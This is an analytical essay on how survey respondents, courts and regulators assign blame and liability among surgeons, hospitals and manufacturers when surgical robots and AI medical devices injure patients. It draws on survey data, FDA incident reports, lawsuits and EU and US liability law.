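*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of iRobotSurgeon, an online survey that ran throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Respondents read five cases in which a patient comes to harm and, for each, chose the party most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party. A few figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from the survey's totals.

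| Case | What happens | Surgeon | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | A surgeon in another country operates by teleoperation; a major vessel bleeds and she cannot stop it with the robot | 68% | 8% |
| Telescope | A robotic telescope malfunctions and misinforms the surgeon about where a vessel lies; the vessel gets cut | 30% at most | 70% |
| Spine | A robot puts a screw in the wrong place while the surgeon supervises; she had programmed it correctly | 24% | 63% |
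| Hip | A surgeon recommends a hip replacement; a robot plans and performs it under her supervision; it goes as planned, but the pain gets worse | 46% | 14% |
| Pancreas | A surgeon refers a patient for a technique that a robot developed and that did well in trials; the robot cannot manage a complication | 33% | 37% |

Respondents named the hospital in 19% of answers about the hip case and 23% about the pancreas case. Across all five cases, they named the surgeon in 40% of answers, the manufacturer in 38%, the hospital in 14% and another party in 7%.

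Jamjoom and colleagues arrange the cases by how much the robot decides. On their reading, people blame the surgeon when she controls the robot and the manufacturer when the robot carries out her plan badly, but disagree about whom to blame when the robot is autonomous. The telescope case fits this reading poorly, because the surgeon makes every decision about the treatment, yet the manufacturer gets its largest share of the blame. In the hip case, the robot plans and performs the whole operation, and the manufacturer's share drops to 14%.

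A simpler explanation is that respondents looked for a mistake. The telescope and the spine robot both failed, but nothing failed in the hip operation, so the surgeon's recommendation was the obvious thing to question. A further 22% chose "another party" for the hip case. Across the survey, people who gave that answer most often commented that nobody was responsible.

The five cases differ in the operation, the injury and what went wrong, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. Respondents could also name only one party, although some wrote that several were responsible. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a Romanian study that would avoid much of this. Each participant will imagine needing facial reconstruction after an injury, with software that does progressively more of the planning. They will rate the responsibility of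 the surgeon, the hospital and the developer separately, and say how far unavoidable medical uncertainty was to blame. The researchers had collected no data when they published the plan in September 2026.

Jamjoom and colleagues think their results support Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure. They point out that a third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the pancreas case, where, by their classification, the robot made all the decisions. But in that story a surgeon referred the patient, and respondents may have blamed her for the referral. The spine case is better evidence, because about a quarter of respondents blamed the surgeon even though an investigation had cleared her programming. Some of them may have thought that, as the supervisor, she should have seen the screw going astray, though the story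 doesn't say whether she could have.

The sample covers 78 countries, but 27 of them had only one respondent each. The team recruited some respondents through collaborators' social media and messaging networks and others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, where they earned a dollar each. Men, people with medical training and the highly educated were overrepresented.

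Health workers in this survey blamed surgeons slightly more than other people did. Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, found the opposite among 216 people in the UK, also recruited through social media. Asked about a "freak robotic malfunction" outside the doctor's control, 62% blamed the manufacturer, close to the figure for the spine case. Medical respondents were more likely than others to blame the manufacturer and less likely to blame the doctor. Neither sample is good enough to show which pattern is typical. In iRobotSurgeon, profession, age, sex, education and past surgery together explained less than 2% of the variation in how often people blamed the surgeon.

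### Control, role and visible care

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a self-driving ambulance in which nobody on board had to touch the wheel or pedals. Most respondents did not assign responsibility by control alone. For a crash during ordinary driving, 21 of the 34 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. Those who named the crew for both ordinary and emergency driving gave it about 85% of the total responsibility.

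These respondents were judging their own profession, so they had no obvious motive to be hard on the crew. Some may have assumed that the crew could take over, because a crew that is "not required" to steer may still be able to. Still, the answers suggest that people attach responsibility to a job as well as to the control that comes with it.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, reports that surgeons in interview studies generally accept that they remain ultimately responsible for the patient, as "captain of the ship". Yet in *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, a survey in Ireland, most surgeons and most medical students wanted several parties to share responsibility for complications involving AI. A surgeon can hold both views if she means that she must look after the patient and answer to him, but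 may not be the only one at fault.

Experiments with mock jurors show that blame can change while control stays the same. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain although software had flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when he had looked both before and after it. In both versions he was free to follow the software and made the same error, but he had visibly taken more trouble when he looked twice. It is fair to consider this, since carelessness matters to blame. But it could also tempt a hospital to add a second look because it protects the doctor, whether or not it helps patients.

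Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also kept the doctor's control constant. They had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected software's advice on chemotherapy dose. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the software had advised the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice 5.5 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.7. Both German groups showed the same pattern. When the advice was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

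The doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from normal practice, so participants had two reasons to judge him more harshly. If people judge robotic surgery in the same way, a surgeon who overrides a robot during a routine step and gets a bad result may face harsher criticism than one who lets it continue. That would discourage her from using the override when she has doubts. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology study, describes a similar pressure on radiologists not to disagree with software. But these experiments involved written advice and images, and nobody has shown that the effect applies to a moving instrument.

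### Perceived agency

In an experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, 164 people read about workplace accidents and divided the blame among a human, a robot and the surroundings. According to the study's abstract, participants gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. NC State's announcement, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, which reproduces the abstract, puts this more strongly, saying that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. In the stories with an autonomous robot, the human monitored the robot instead of operating it, so the shift in blame may reflect the human's reduced control as well as what people thought of the robot.

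In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) varied only whether accident descriptions referred to "an autonomous robot" or "a machine". In their first experiment, 145 people read about accidents in settings that included surgery, cleaning and manufacturing. In one accident, a metal rod that the device was moving impaled a worker's shoulder. Participants credited the "robot" with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control, and blamed it about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale. A second experiment with 143 people gave a similar result.

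This effect is small but hard to justify, because the label gave participants no information about what anyone in the story could have seen or prevented. Participants blamed a manager who was directly responsible for safety the same amount whichever word the story used. People can therefore blame a robot without blaming the people around it any less. Furlough and his co-authors could not have observed this, because their participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame.

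Judgments of blame also seem to depend on what people can learn about a robot's decisions. Jamjoom and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), in which people blamed the humans involved less when an autonomous robot was more transparent about its decisions. This is plausible if the explanation shows that the cause lay in the robot. The case is different for a surgeon who could read the explanation *before* the accident, because she had a better chance to prevent it.

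iRobotSurgeon did not list the robot itself among the possible answers, which may have affected the results. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm from generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. At first, 36% gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that it could not bear fault and asked for a new division among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system. Part of the AI's share often went to the victim or the user. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The user of a surgical robot is the surgeon, so a questionnaire without the robot may add to her share.

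### The ability to pay

People may also blame whoever can afford to compensate the patient, but the iRobotSurgeon answers suggest that this isn't a general explanation. The robot manufacturer's share of the blame was 14% after the hip operation and 63% after the spine operation, though the manufacturer is presumably equally rich in both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people adjust fault to reach a financial result. They taught some participants legal rules under which a small change in someone's percentage of fault, if it crossed a threshold, could decide whether the victim received anything or whether one defendant might have to pay for everything. A calculator on the screen showed the resulting payments as participants entered their percentages. Few moved anyone's fault across a threshold. The experiment did not reveal who was rich, so it did not test whether people single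 out the wealthiest party.

Earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues review suggests that people separate blame from payment to some extent. Valerie Hans found no support for a simple "deep pockets" explanation of how jurors treat companies. The jurors did hold companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, which can look like a deep-pockets effect. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

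### Willingness to have the operation

Many surveys about surgical robots measure whether people would accept one, which reveals little about whom they would blame for an injury. In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,221 American adults, who were more favourable to robots that a surgeon controls or that only guide the surgeon than to fully autonomous ones. Someone who would refuse autonomous surgery might blame an injury on the manufacturer, the surgeon who offered the operation, or the hospital that bought the robot.

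In the ambulance survey, respondents trusted the vehicle less and felt more anxious about it during emergency driving than during ordinary driving, but 30 of the 34 named the same party as most responsible in both situations.

Interviews with patients are more informative about what they expect of a surgeon beforehand. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a hospital in Tennessee. Of these patients, 56% were highly willing to have a semi-autonomous robot operate on them. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process, and only 14% were highly willing to let the robot control decisions that could leave them disabled. One woman feared a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Promising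 that a surgeon will be present does not address her worry about whether there would be time to override the robot. Fewer than one in ten of the people the team contacted took part, so these patients may be unusually interested in the subject.

### Popular judgement and deserved blame

Hospitals and manufacturers have good reason to study these answers. A patient who expects her surgeon to be in control, and learns after an injury that the surgeon was only watching, is likely to feel deceived. The answers to the pancreas case also suggest that disputes may follow. Since 37% blamed the manufacturer, 33% the surgeon and 23% the hospital, each can expect accusations, but also many people who blame one of the others. Jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, though, so their verdicts may differ from the first impressions of people who have read one paragraph.

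Many people also lack the facts they need to judge who had control. Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, surveyed 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Although 85% had heard of robotic surgery, only 38% knew that a surgeon operates the arms from a console. Someone who thinks a da Vinci robot operates by itself may excuse the surgeon for harm, even though the surgeon controlled every movement.

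Even if respondents were better informed, a majority view among them would not prove who is responsible. If all 2,191 respondents had blamed the surgeon for the misplaced screw, that would not show that she could have noticed it in time. If blame requires control, it would be unfair to blame her without knowing that she could have.

In the example of the man who presses a button without knowing that it starts a treadmill, philosophers specify what he knew and could do, and then consider what difference that makes. This is a reason to rely on their judgements about invented cases while dismissing the public's, which may otherwise seem arbitrary. Researchers could vary these facts in the spine case. In one version, the screen would show the screw drifting ten seconds before it reached the spinal cord, and in another, it would show nothing unusual. If people blamed the surgeon equally in both,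 someone would have to explain why her chance to prevent the injury did not matter, or conclude that the respondents had overlooked it.

Public expectations can still affect what a surgeon owes her patients. If a patient agrees to a robotic operation because she believes the surgeon will watch every stitch, and the surgeon knows this, the surgeon has a duty to correct the patient's belief before the operation or to watch every stitch, whatever most survey respondents would say.

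## Incident reports, court cases and liability law

After a real injury, someone has to find out what went wrong, unlike in a vignette, where the researchers state it. The main public collection of such cases in the United States is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have similar duties when a patient dies or suffers serious harm, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Because a possible link is enough, a report shows that someone suspected the device but does not establish the cause.

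### What the robot reports contain

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used language-processing software to analyse reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review of litigation and complications, gives their totals: 10,624 reports from roughly 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 on, reports of injury or death stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

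The most common specific failure was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient, which occurred in 14.7% of reports. Electrical arcing occurred in 10.5% and unintended instrument activation in 8.6%, while system or software errors accounted for only 5%. Most of the robots in use in those years were teleoperated and had almost no autonomy, so these reports are poor evidence about functional autonomy. They do show that a surgeon can lose control of a robot even when it has little autonomy.

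In 7.3% of the events, the team stopped using the robot and finished the operation without it. Real cases of people taking over from a machine are otherwise hard to find, but the percentage doesn't show how quickly the surgeons reacted or how well they operated by hand.

### The 77% claim

According to Di Paolo and colleagues, 77% of adverse events with the da Vinci were specific to the device, meaning that the device played a significant part in causing them. The claim rests on MAUDE reports from 2009 to 2012, which Gupta and colleagues classified by severity in 2017. Haltaufderheide and colleagues reject the 77% figure. The reports include incidents during preparation for surgery, some before the robot had touched anyone, so it is not the share of injuries that the device caused.

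Outcomes were moderate in 17.73% of the incidents, severe in 4.44% and life-threatening in 2.89%, or about 25% in all. Out of every 100 reports, 77 are specific to the device and 25 describe at least moderate harm. Because these add up to 102, at least 2 reports must belong to both groups, and all 25 could. The device might therefore have played a part in anywhere from 8% to 100% of the incidents with at least moderate harm.

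Haltaufderheide and colleagues still think it likely that the robot contributed to a considerable number of the bad outcomes. That is plausible given what is known about broken instruments, but these percentages do not establish it.

A report of harm may also describe a human mistake rather than a device failure. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* sorts 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 into 2,084 with harm to the patient and 2,484 without. In its example of harm, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. In its example of no harm, an endoscope's lens broke before the operation began.

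Reports of harm make up 46% of that collection, compared with 14% for deaths and injuries in the earlier one. The two teams classified reports differently, and the proportion also changes whenever manufacturers report more or fewer harmless faults, so the difference doesn't show that robots had become three times as dangerous.

### Missing and duplicate reports

Even a simple count of incident reports can mislead. For *Robotic stapler use*, researchers searched MAUDE for problems with two robotic staplers and got 454 results. They removed 124 duplicates, then reports that were incomplete, unrelated or lacked enough detail to show a cause, which left 225.

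Missing reports are a harder problem because they can't be counted using the database alone. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite evidence from Geiger and Hirschl that complications and malfunctions frequently go unreported. In 2013 Cooper and colleagues compared the database with court records and news stories and found injuries from robotic surgery that had no proper report. Their method could only find cases that had reached the courts or the news.

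Underreporting probably affects some causes more than others. A snapped instrument is easy to recognise because a piece of metal has broken off. When a badly placed stitch leaks days later, the surgeon may blame poor blood supply and not think to report the robot. As robots take over more decisions, more of their mistakes could be hard to recognise in this way.

Some orthopaedic robots plan and cut, but the database's reports on them also mostly describe machines that broke, with little about machines that worked but made bad decisions. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports from 2017 to 2021, and 55.7% of them were hardware failures during the operation.

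### Reports on AI-assisted devices

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation from February that appears in Tuoi Tre News, covers devices whose software includes machine learning. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, because it moves nothing, but a surgeon who relies on it could make the same kind of mistake as one who relies on a robot's map.

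The system was on the market for about three years before the company added AI to it in 2021, and in that time the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

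The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI was at fault. Reuters does not give the number of operations before and after the change, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects its AI with any injury.

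Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing in Texas. According to one patient's lawyer, the surgeon's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, he controlled every movement of the instrument but did not know enough to guide it safely. Whether that excuses him would depend on whether he had reason to distrust the display. The other suit alleges that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems before it released the AI version. Reuters could not establish whether he did, and the company denies the allegations in both suits.

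Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share may not show how often software was at fault, because a hospital that sees a wrong image on a screen may not know whether an algorithm or a cable caused it.

### Three lawsuits over robots

In 2006 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a case about ROBODOC, a robot that had milled a patient's thigh bone for an artificial hip in the 1990s. She was left with nerve damage. The court held that surgeons may use a new method but must tell the patient that it is new and may carry unknown risks. She still lost her case, because nerve damage was a known risk of hip replacement and her doctors had warned her of it.

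The duty in that case fell on the doctors and applied before treatment. The court did not have to decide who is responsible for a robot's cut, because the patient had not proved an error in the treatment. Its reasoning on consent fits Datteri's concern about robots that work normally but have effects nobody has studied. But it also means that a patient who receives incomplete information about a robot can have no claim if she suffers a harm she had been told about.

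In 2017, the Supreme Court of Washington state decided *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case against the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot. A surgeon performing his first unsupervised operation with the robot had removed Fred Taylor's prostate in 2008. The company advised surgeons to start with simple cases and not to operate on obese patients, and Taylor was severely obese. He suffered serious complications and died four years later. A jury found for the company, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital.

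American manufacturers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, known in law as a learned intermediary. The court held that warning the doctor did not fulfil the manufacturer's separate duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. This is sensible because a hospital that doesn't know how hard a robot is to learn cannot set a reasonable standard for training. Although the surgeon in this case controlled every movement, the decision depended on what people needed to know long before the operation.

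In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation in 2005, and the team could not get it working. The surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. The patient, who afterwards suffered pain and erectile dysfunction, sued the manufacturer but brought no expert to testify that the robot was defective or that the failure had caused his injuries. He argued that the breakdown was obvious enough without expert testimony. A federal court dismissed the claim, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

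Everyone accepted that the robot had stopped, but the patient couldn't show that this caused his injuries, which might have followed the operation anyway. He lost for lack of proof, though a loss like this can look like a responsibility gap. The judgment leaves open whether anyone was responsible.

### The duty of human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a rule about control itself. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

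- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. A separate article requires professional users of the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

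This comes close to what philosophers and engineers require for meaningful control, and it places most of the burden on the manufacturer and the hospital. The surgeon with four seconds to object to each stitch has a stop button but cannot oversee the robot effectively, so a manufacturer that set the four-second limit has arguably broken the rule. The manufacturer could dispute this, because Article 14 does not mention time. Technical standards might settle the question, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which concerns quality management.

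None of this binds the makers of surgical robots yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lawyers may have to settle whether that includes a public hospital's robot. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

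Once the rules apply, they will cover foreign manufacturers that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will not cover every robot with functional autonomy, because the Act defines AI by the ability to infer from inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A camera that has learned to follow the surgeon's instruments would meet this definition, while a bone mill that plans its cuts with conventional geometry might not, even though the surgeon has more to lose from a mistake by the mill.

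Article 14 may never apply to medical robots in full. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that the medical industry wanted a single set of rules under the EU's medical device law and failed to get it in the omnibus. But the European Commission had already proposed, in December 2025, to make the device law the main framework and to apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept that proposal in its vote on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members earn money from independent tests, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such tests could endanger patients. As of 5 December 2026, the reform is not law.

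### The manufacturer's control after the sale

The AI Act does not provide compensation, so an injured patient in Europe relies on national malpractice law and the rules about defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so a robot that a hospital already owns stays under the old directive of 1985.

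Both directives impose strict liability, but the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The new directive states that software is a product. It also extends the manufacturer's liability over time through the concept of the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has this control if it supplies updates or modifications, authorises someone else to do so, or is merely able to supply updates.

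Suppose the maker of a bone-milling robot releases an update in 2029 that makes the robot worse at detecting when the leg moves. Under the old rules, the maker could have argued that the robot was not defective when it left the factory. Under the new rules, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update within the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the hospital received a safety update but never installed it, the maker has a better defence and the hospital would have to explain why it didn't.

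This kind of control requires much less than the kind that justifies blame. A company may be able to send an update even if none of its engineers could have known that the robot needed one. Blaming the engineers would be unfair, but making the company pay can still be fair, because it profits from the robot, can spread the cost over its customers, and is better placed than a patient to look for faults.

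A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control. Retraining the software on the hospital's own operations might count as such a modification. Choosing a shorter approval window from the maker's menu probably would not, even though it could be more dangerous than retraining. In that case, an injured patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law against the hospital.

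Patients will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once Article 14 applies to a robot, inadequate human oversight could help a patient win compensation. These rules might have helped the patient in *Mracek* to prove a defect. He would still have had to establish causation, although a court can presume that too when the technical difficulties are excessive and the claim is likely to be true.

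Strict liability does not cover every injury. A robot that is as safe as people are entitled to expect is not defective, even if it harms someone. In a 2015 case against Boston Scientific over pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has an abnormal risk of failure, every device in the group can count as defective, including one that has not failed. Whether a risk is abnormal depends on what it is compared with. If a robot misplaces one stitch in a thousand and good surgeons misplace five, it isn't obvious that the robot is defective. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

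The Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, including the fault of users such as hospitals. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

American patients injured by a surgical robot can usually bring a malpractice claim, a product liability claim or both. In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the patient must show a defect in the robot's manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturer is liable for manufacturing defects no matter how careful it was. For design and warnings, courts in many states ask whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonably available,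 which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was at fault.

| Claim | Who pays | Does it require fault? | What control has to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US malpractice | The surgeon, usually through an insurer | Yes | Depends on what a competent surgeon could have noticed and done |
| Employer's liability | The hospital, for its employees | An employee must be at fault, but not the hospital | The hospital directs the employee's work |
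| US manufacturing defect | The manufacturer | No | Very little; the defect is enough |
| US design or warning defect | The manufacturer | In many states, something close to it | Depends on choices made before the sale |
| New EU directive | Mainly the manufacturer | No, but the product must be defective | Determines how long the manufacturer answers for changes |

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can generally still sue over devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to existing ones, which include 44 of the 49 surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' count. Accepting a lighter review in exchange for more room to sue is reasonable if patients can find the evidence to win.

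The division worked fairly well while it was clear whether the surgeon or the machine had made the mistake. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect autonomy to make this less clear, because surgeon, staff and robot increasingly share the performance and the oversight. The manufacturer can then argue that the surgeon should have intervened, while the surgeon can argue that the robot should not have needed her to. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard contract clauses called Robo-Terms, modelled on the international trade clauses that settle who bears which risks when goods are shipped. Such clauses could spare hospitals and manufacturers some disputes, but the patient has not signed the contract. A large manufacturer might also use them to push responsibility onto a small hospital that has no control over the software.

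### Should the makers of autonomous diagnostic AI be liable?

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without an eye specialist. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues argued in 2020 that the creators of autonomous systems should accept liability for harm the systems cause when used properly. The American Medical Association had taken a similar position in 2019, saying that developers are best able to manage the risk of a misdiagnosis by an autonomous system and should carry insurance for it.

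The argument is that responsibility should follow control. A family doctor uses the system because she cannot read the retina well herself, so she has no way to check the result and should not have to answer for a wrong one. The company chose the training data, tested the system and set the level of confidence required for a result. The doctor remains responsible for what she does control, such as using the system on the right patients and referring those who test positive.

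For surgery, the argument supports holding the manufacturer liable to the extent that the surgeon cannot verify what the robot does. The manufacturer would then bear more liability when a robot stitches tiny vessels than when it plans a hip replacement.

A drawback is that liability would depend on the label "autonomous". A company could try to avoid liability by calling its system an assistant and adding a button for the doctor to approve each result. The doctor would then be the one who had decided, even though she would be no better able to read a retina than before. Courts should look at whether the user could check the result, whatever the manufacturer calls the product.

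### Robots as legal persons

In its 2017 resolution on a special legal status for robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic persons" that would be responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. In 2018, more than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems should not have legal personality. Neither the AI Act nor the new Product Liability Directive gives AI systems such a status.

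The proposal to give robots legal personhood did not require them to have moral autonomy, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they feel guilt. Unlike a company, however, a robot would have only the money its maker or owner gave it. If that fund were large enough to compensate injured patients, it would amount to compulsory insurance, which a legislature can introduce without creating a new kind of legal person. If it were too small, patients would not be fully compensated and could not claim the rest from the maker or owner.

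An electronic person could not take over anyone's guilt either. O'Sullivan and colleagues divide responsibility into accountability, liability and culpability, and consider a robot's culpability unthinkable with present technology. They expect culpability to stay with a human, but do not make clear that it should do so only if some human was at fault.

### Answering for what one could not prevent

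In an ordinary malpractice case, a supervisor should not be liable for an injury she could not have prevented, because the patient has to show that more care would have avoided the harm. Law and ethics largely agree on this. But there are several ways a surgeon can be held liable for harm she could not control.

Courts measure care by what a competent surgeon would have done, and make little allowance for inexperience. A surgeon on her third robotic operation may be liable for missing a fault that an expert would have seen at once, even if she lacked the experience to recognise it. Holding her liable is usually defensible, because she could have declined to operate until she was ready. It is less defensible if the hospital told her that two supervised cases were enough and she had no way of knowing better. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite a study of 42 American training policies, which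 required an average of about three cases before a surgeon could use the robot. They report that basic proficiency takes about five to 20 cases.

Some courts have shifted the burden of explanation to defendants when the patient was unconscious and cannot say who hurt him. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation in California with an injured shoulder. The state's Supreme Court allowed him to call on everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. A surgeon facing the same burden after a robotic operation might have to show that she was not careless, and she would depend on the robot's records to do it. If the manufacturer holds those records, she could lose for lack of evidence about a machine she had no control over.

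Some American courts also used to treat the surgeon as the "captain of the ship", liable for the negligence of everyone in the operating room. Most have abandoned or narrowed the doctrine, since nurses and anaesthetists have their own expertise and usually their own employer. The doctrine would be a poor precedent for robots. It was unfair to hold surgeons responsible for everything a nurse did, even though they could expect a nurse to understand their orders, and they can't expect the same of a robot.

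O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a surgeon is operating by remote control when the connection fails, and the robot continues by itself to save the patient. They hold the surgeon responsible until the robot takes over and ask who is responsible afterwards. She can then neither see nor stop the robot, so she could be blamed only for earlier decisions, such as going ahead with an operation that could have waited when she knew the connection was unreliable. The manufacturer could still have to pay compensation if the autonomous mode was defective.

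In the United States, making a doctor pay for an injury is hard to separate from blaming the doctor. An insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise. Insurers must report settlements too. Although a settlement does not prove malpractice, a surgeon who settles because a trial is too risky gets a record that a manufacturer's engineer never will. Making surgeons strictly liable for robots would give careful surgeons such records through bad luck. Strict liability fits a manufacturer or a hospital better, since either can pay without anyone's professional reputation depending on it.

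Settlements also keep other people from learning what went wrong and who was at fault. Because Taylor's family settled with the surgeon and the hospital before the trial, the court never decided how much of the fault was the surgeon's, though it wrote at length about the manufacturer's duties. In 2014 Intuitive Surgical set aside tens of millions of dollars to settle product liability claims over the da Vinci, and no jury would decide the claims it settled. In the TruDi cases, a protective order covers the medical records that might show what the surgeon could see. If those cases also settle, the public will have only a few allegations and a denial, and other surgeons who use the system will not learn whether to trust its display.
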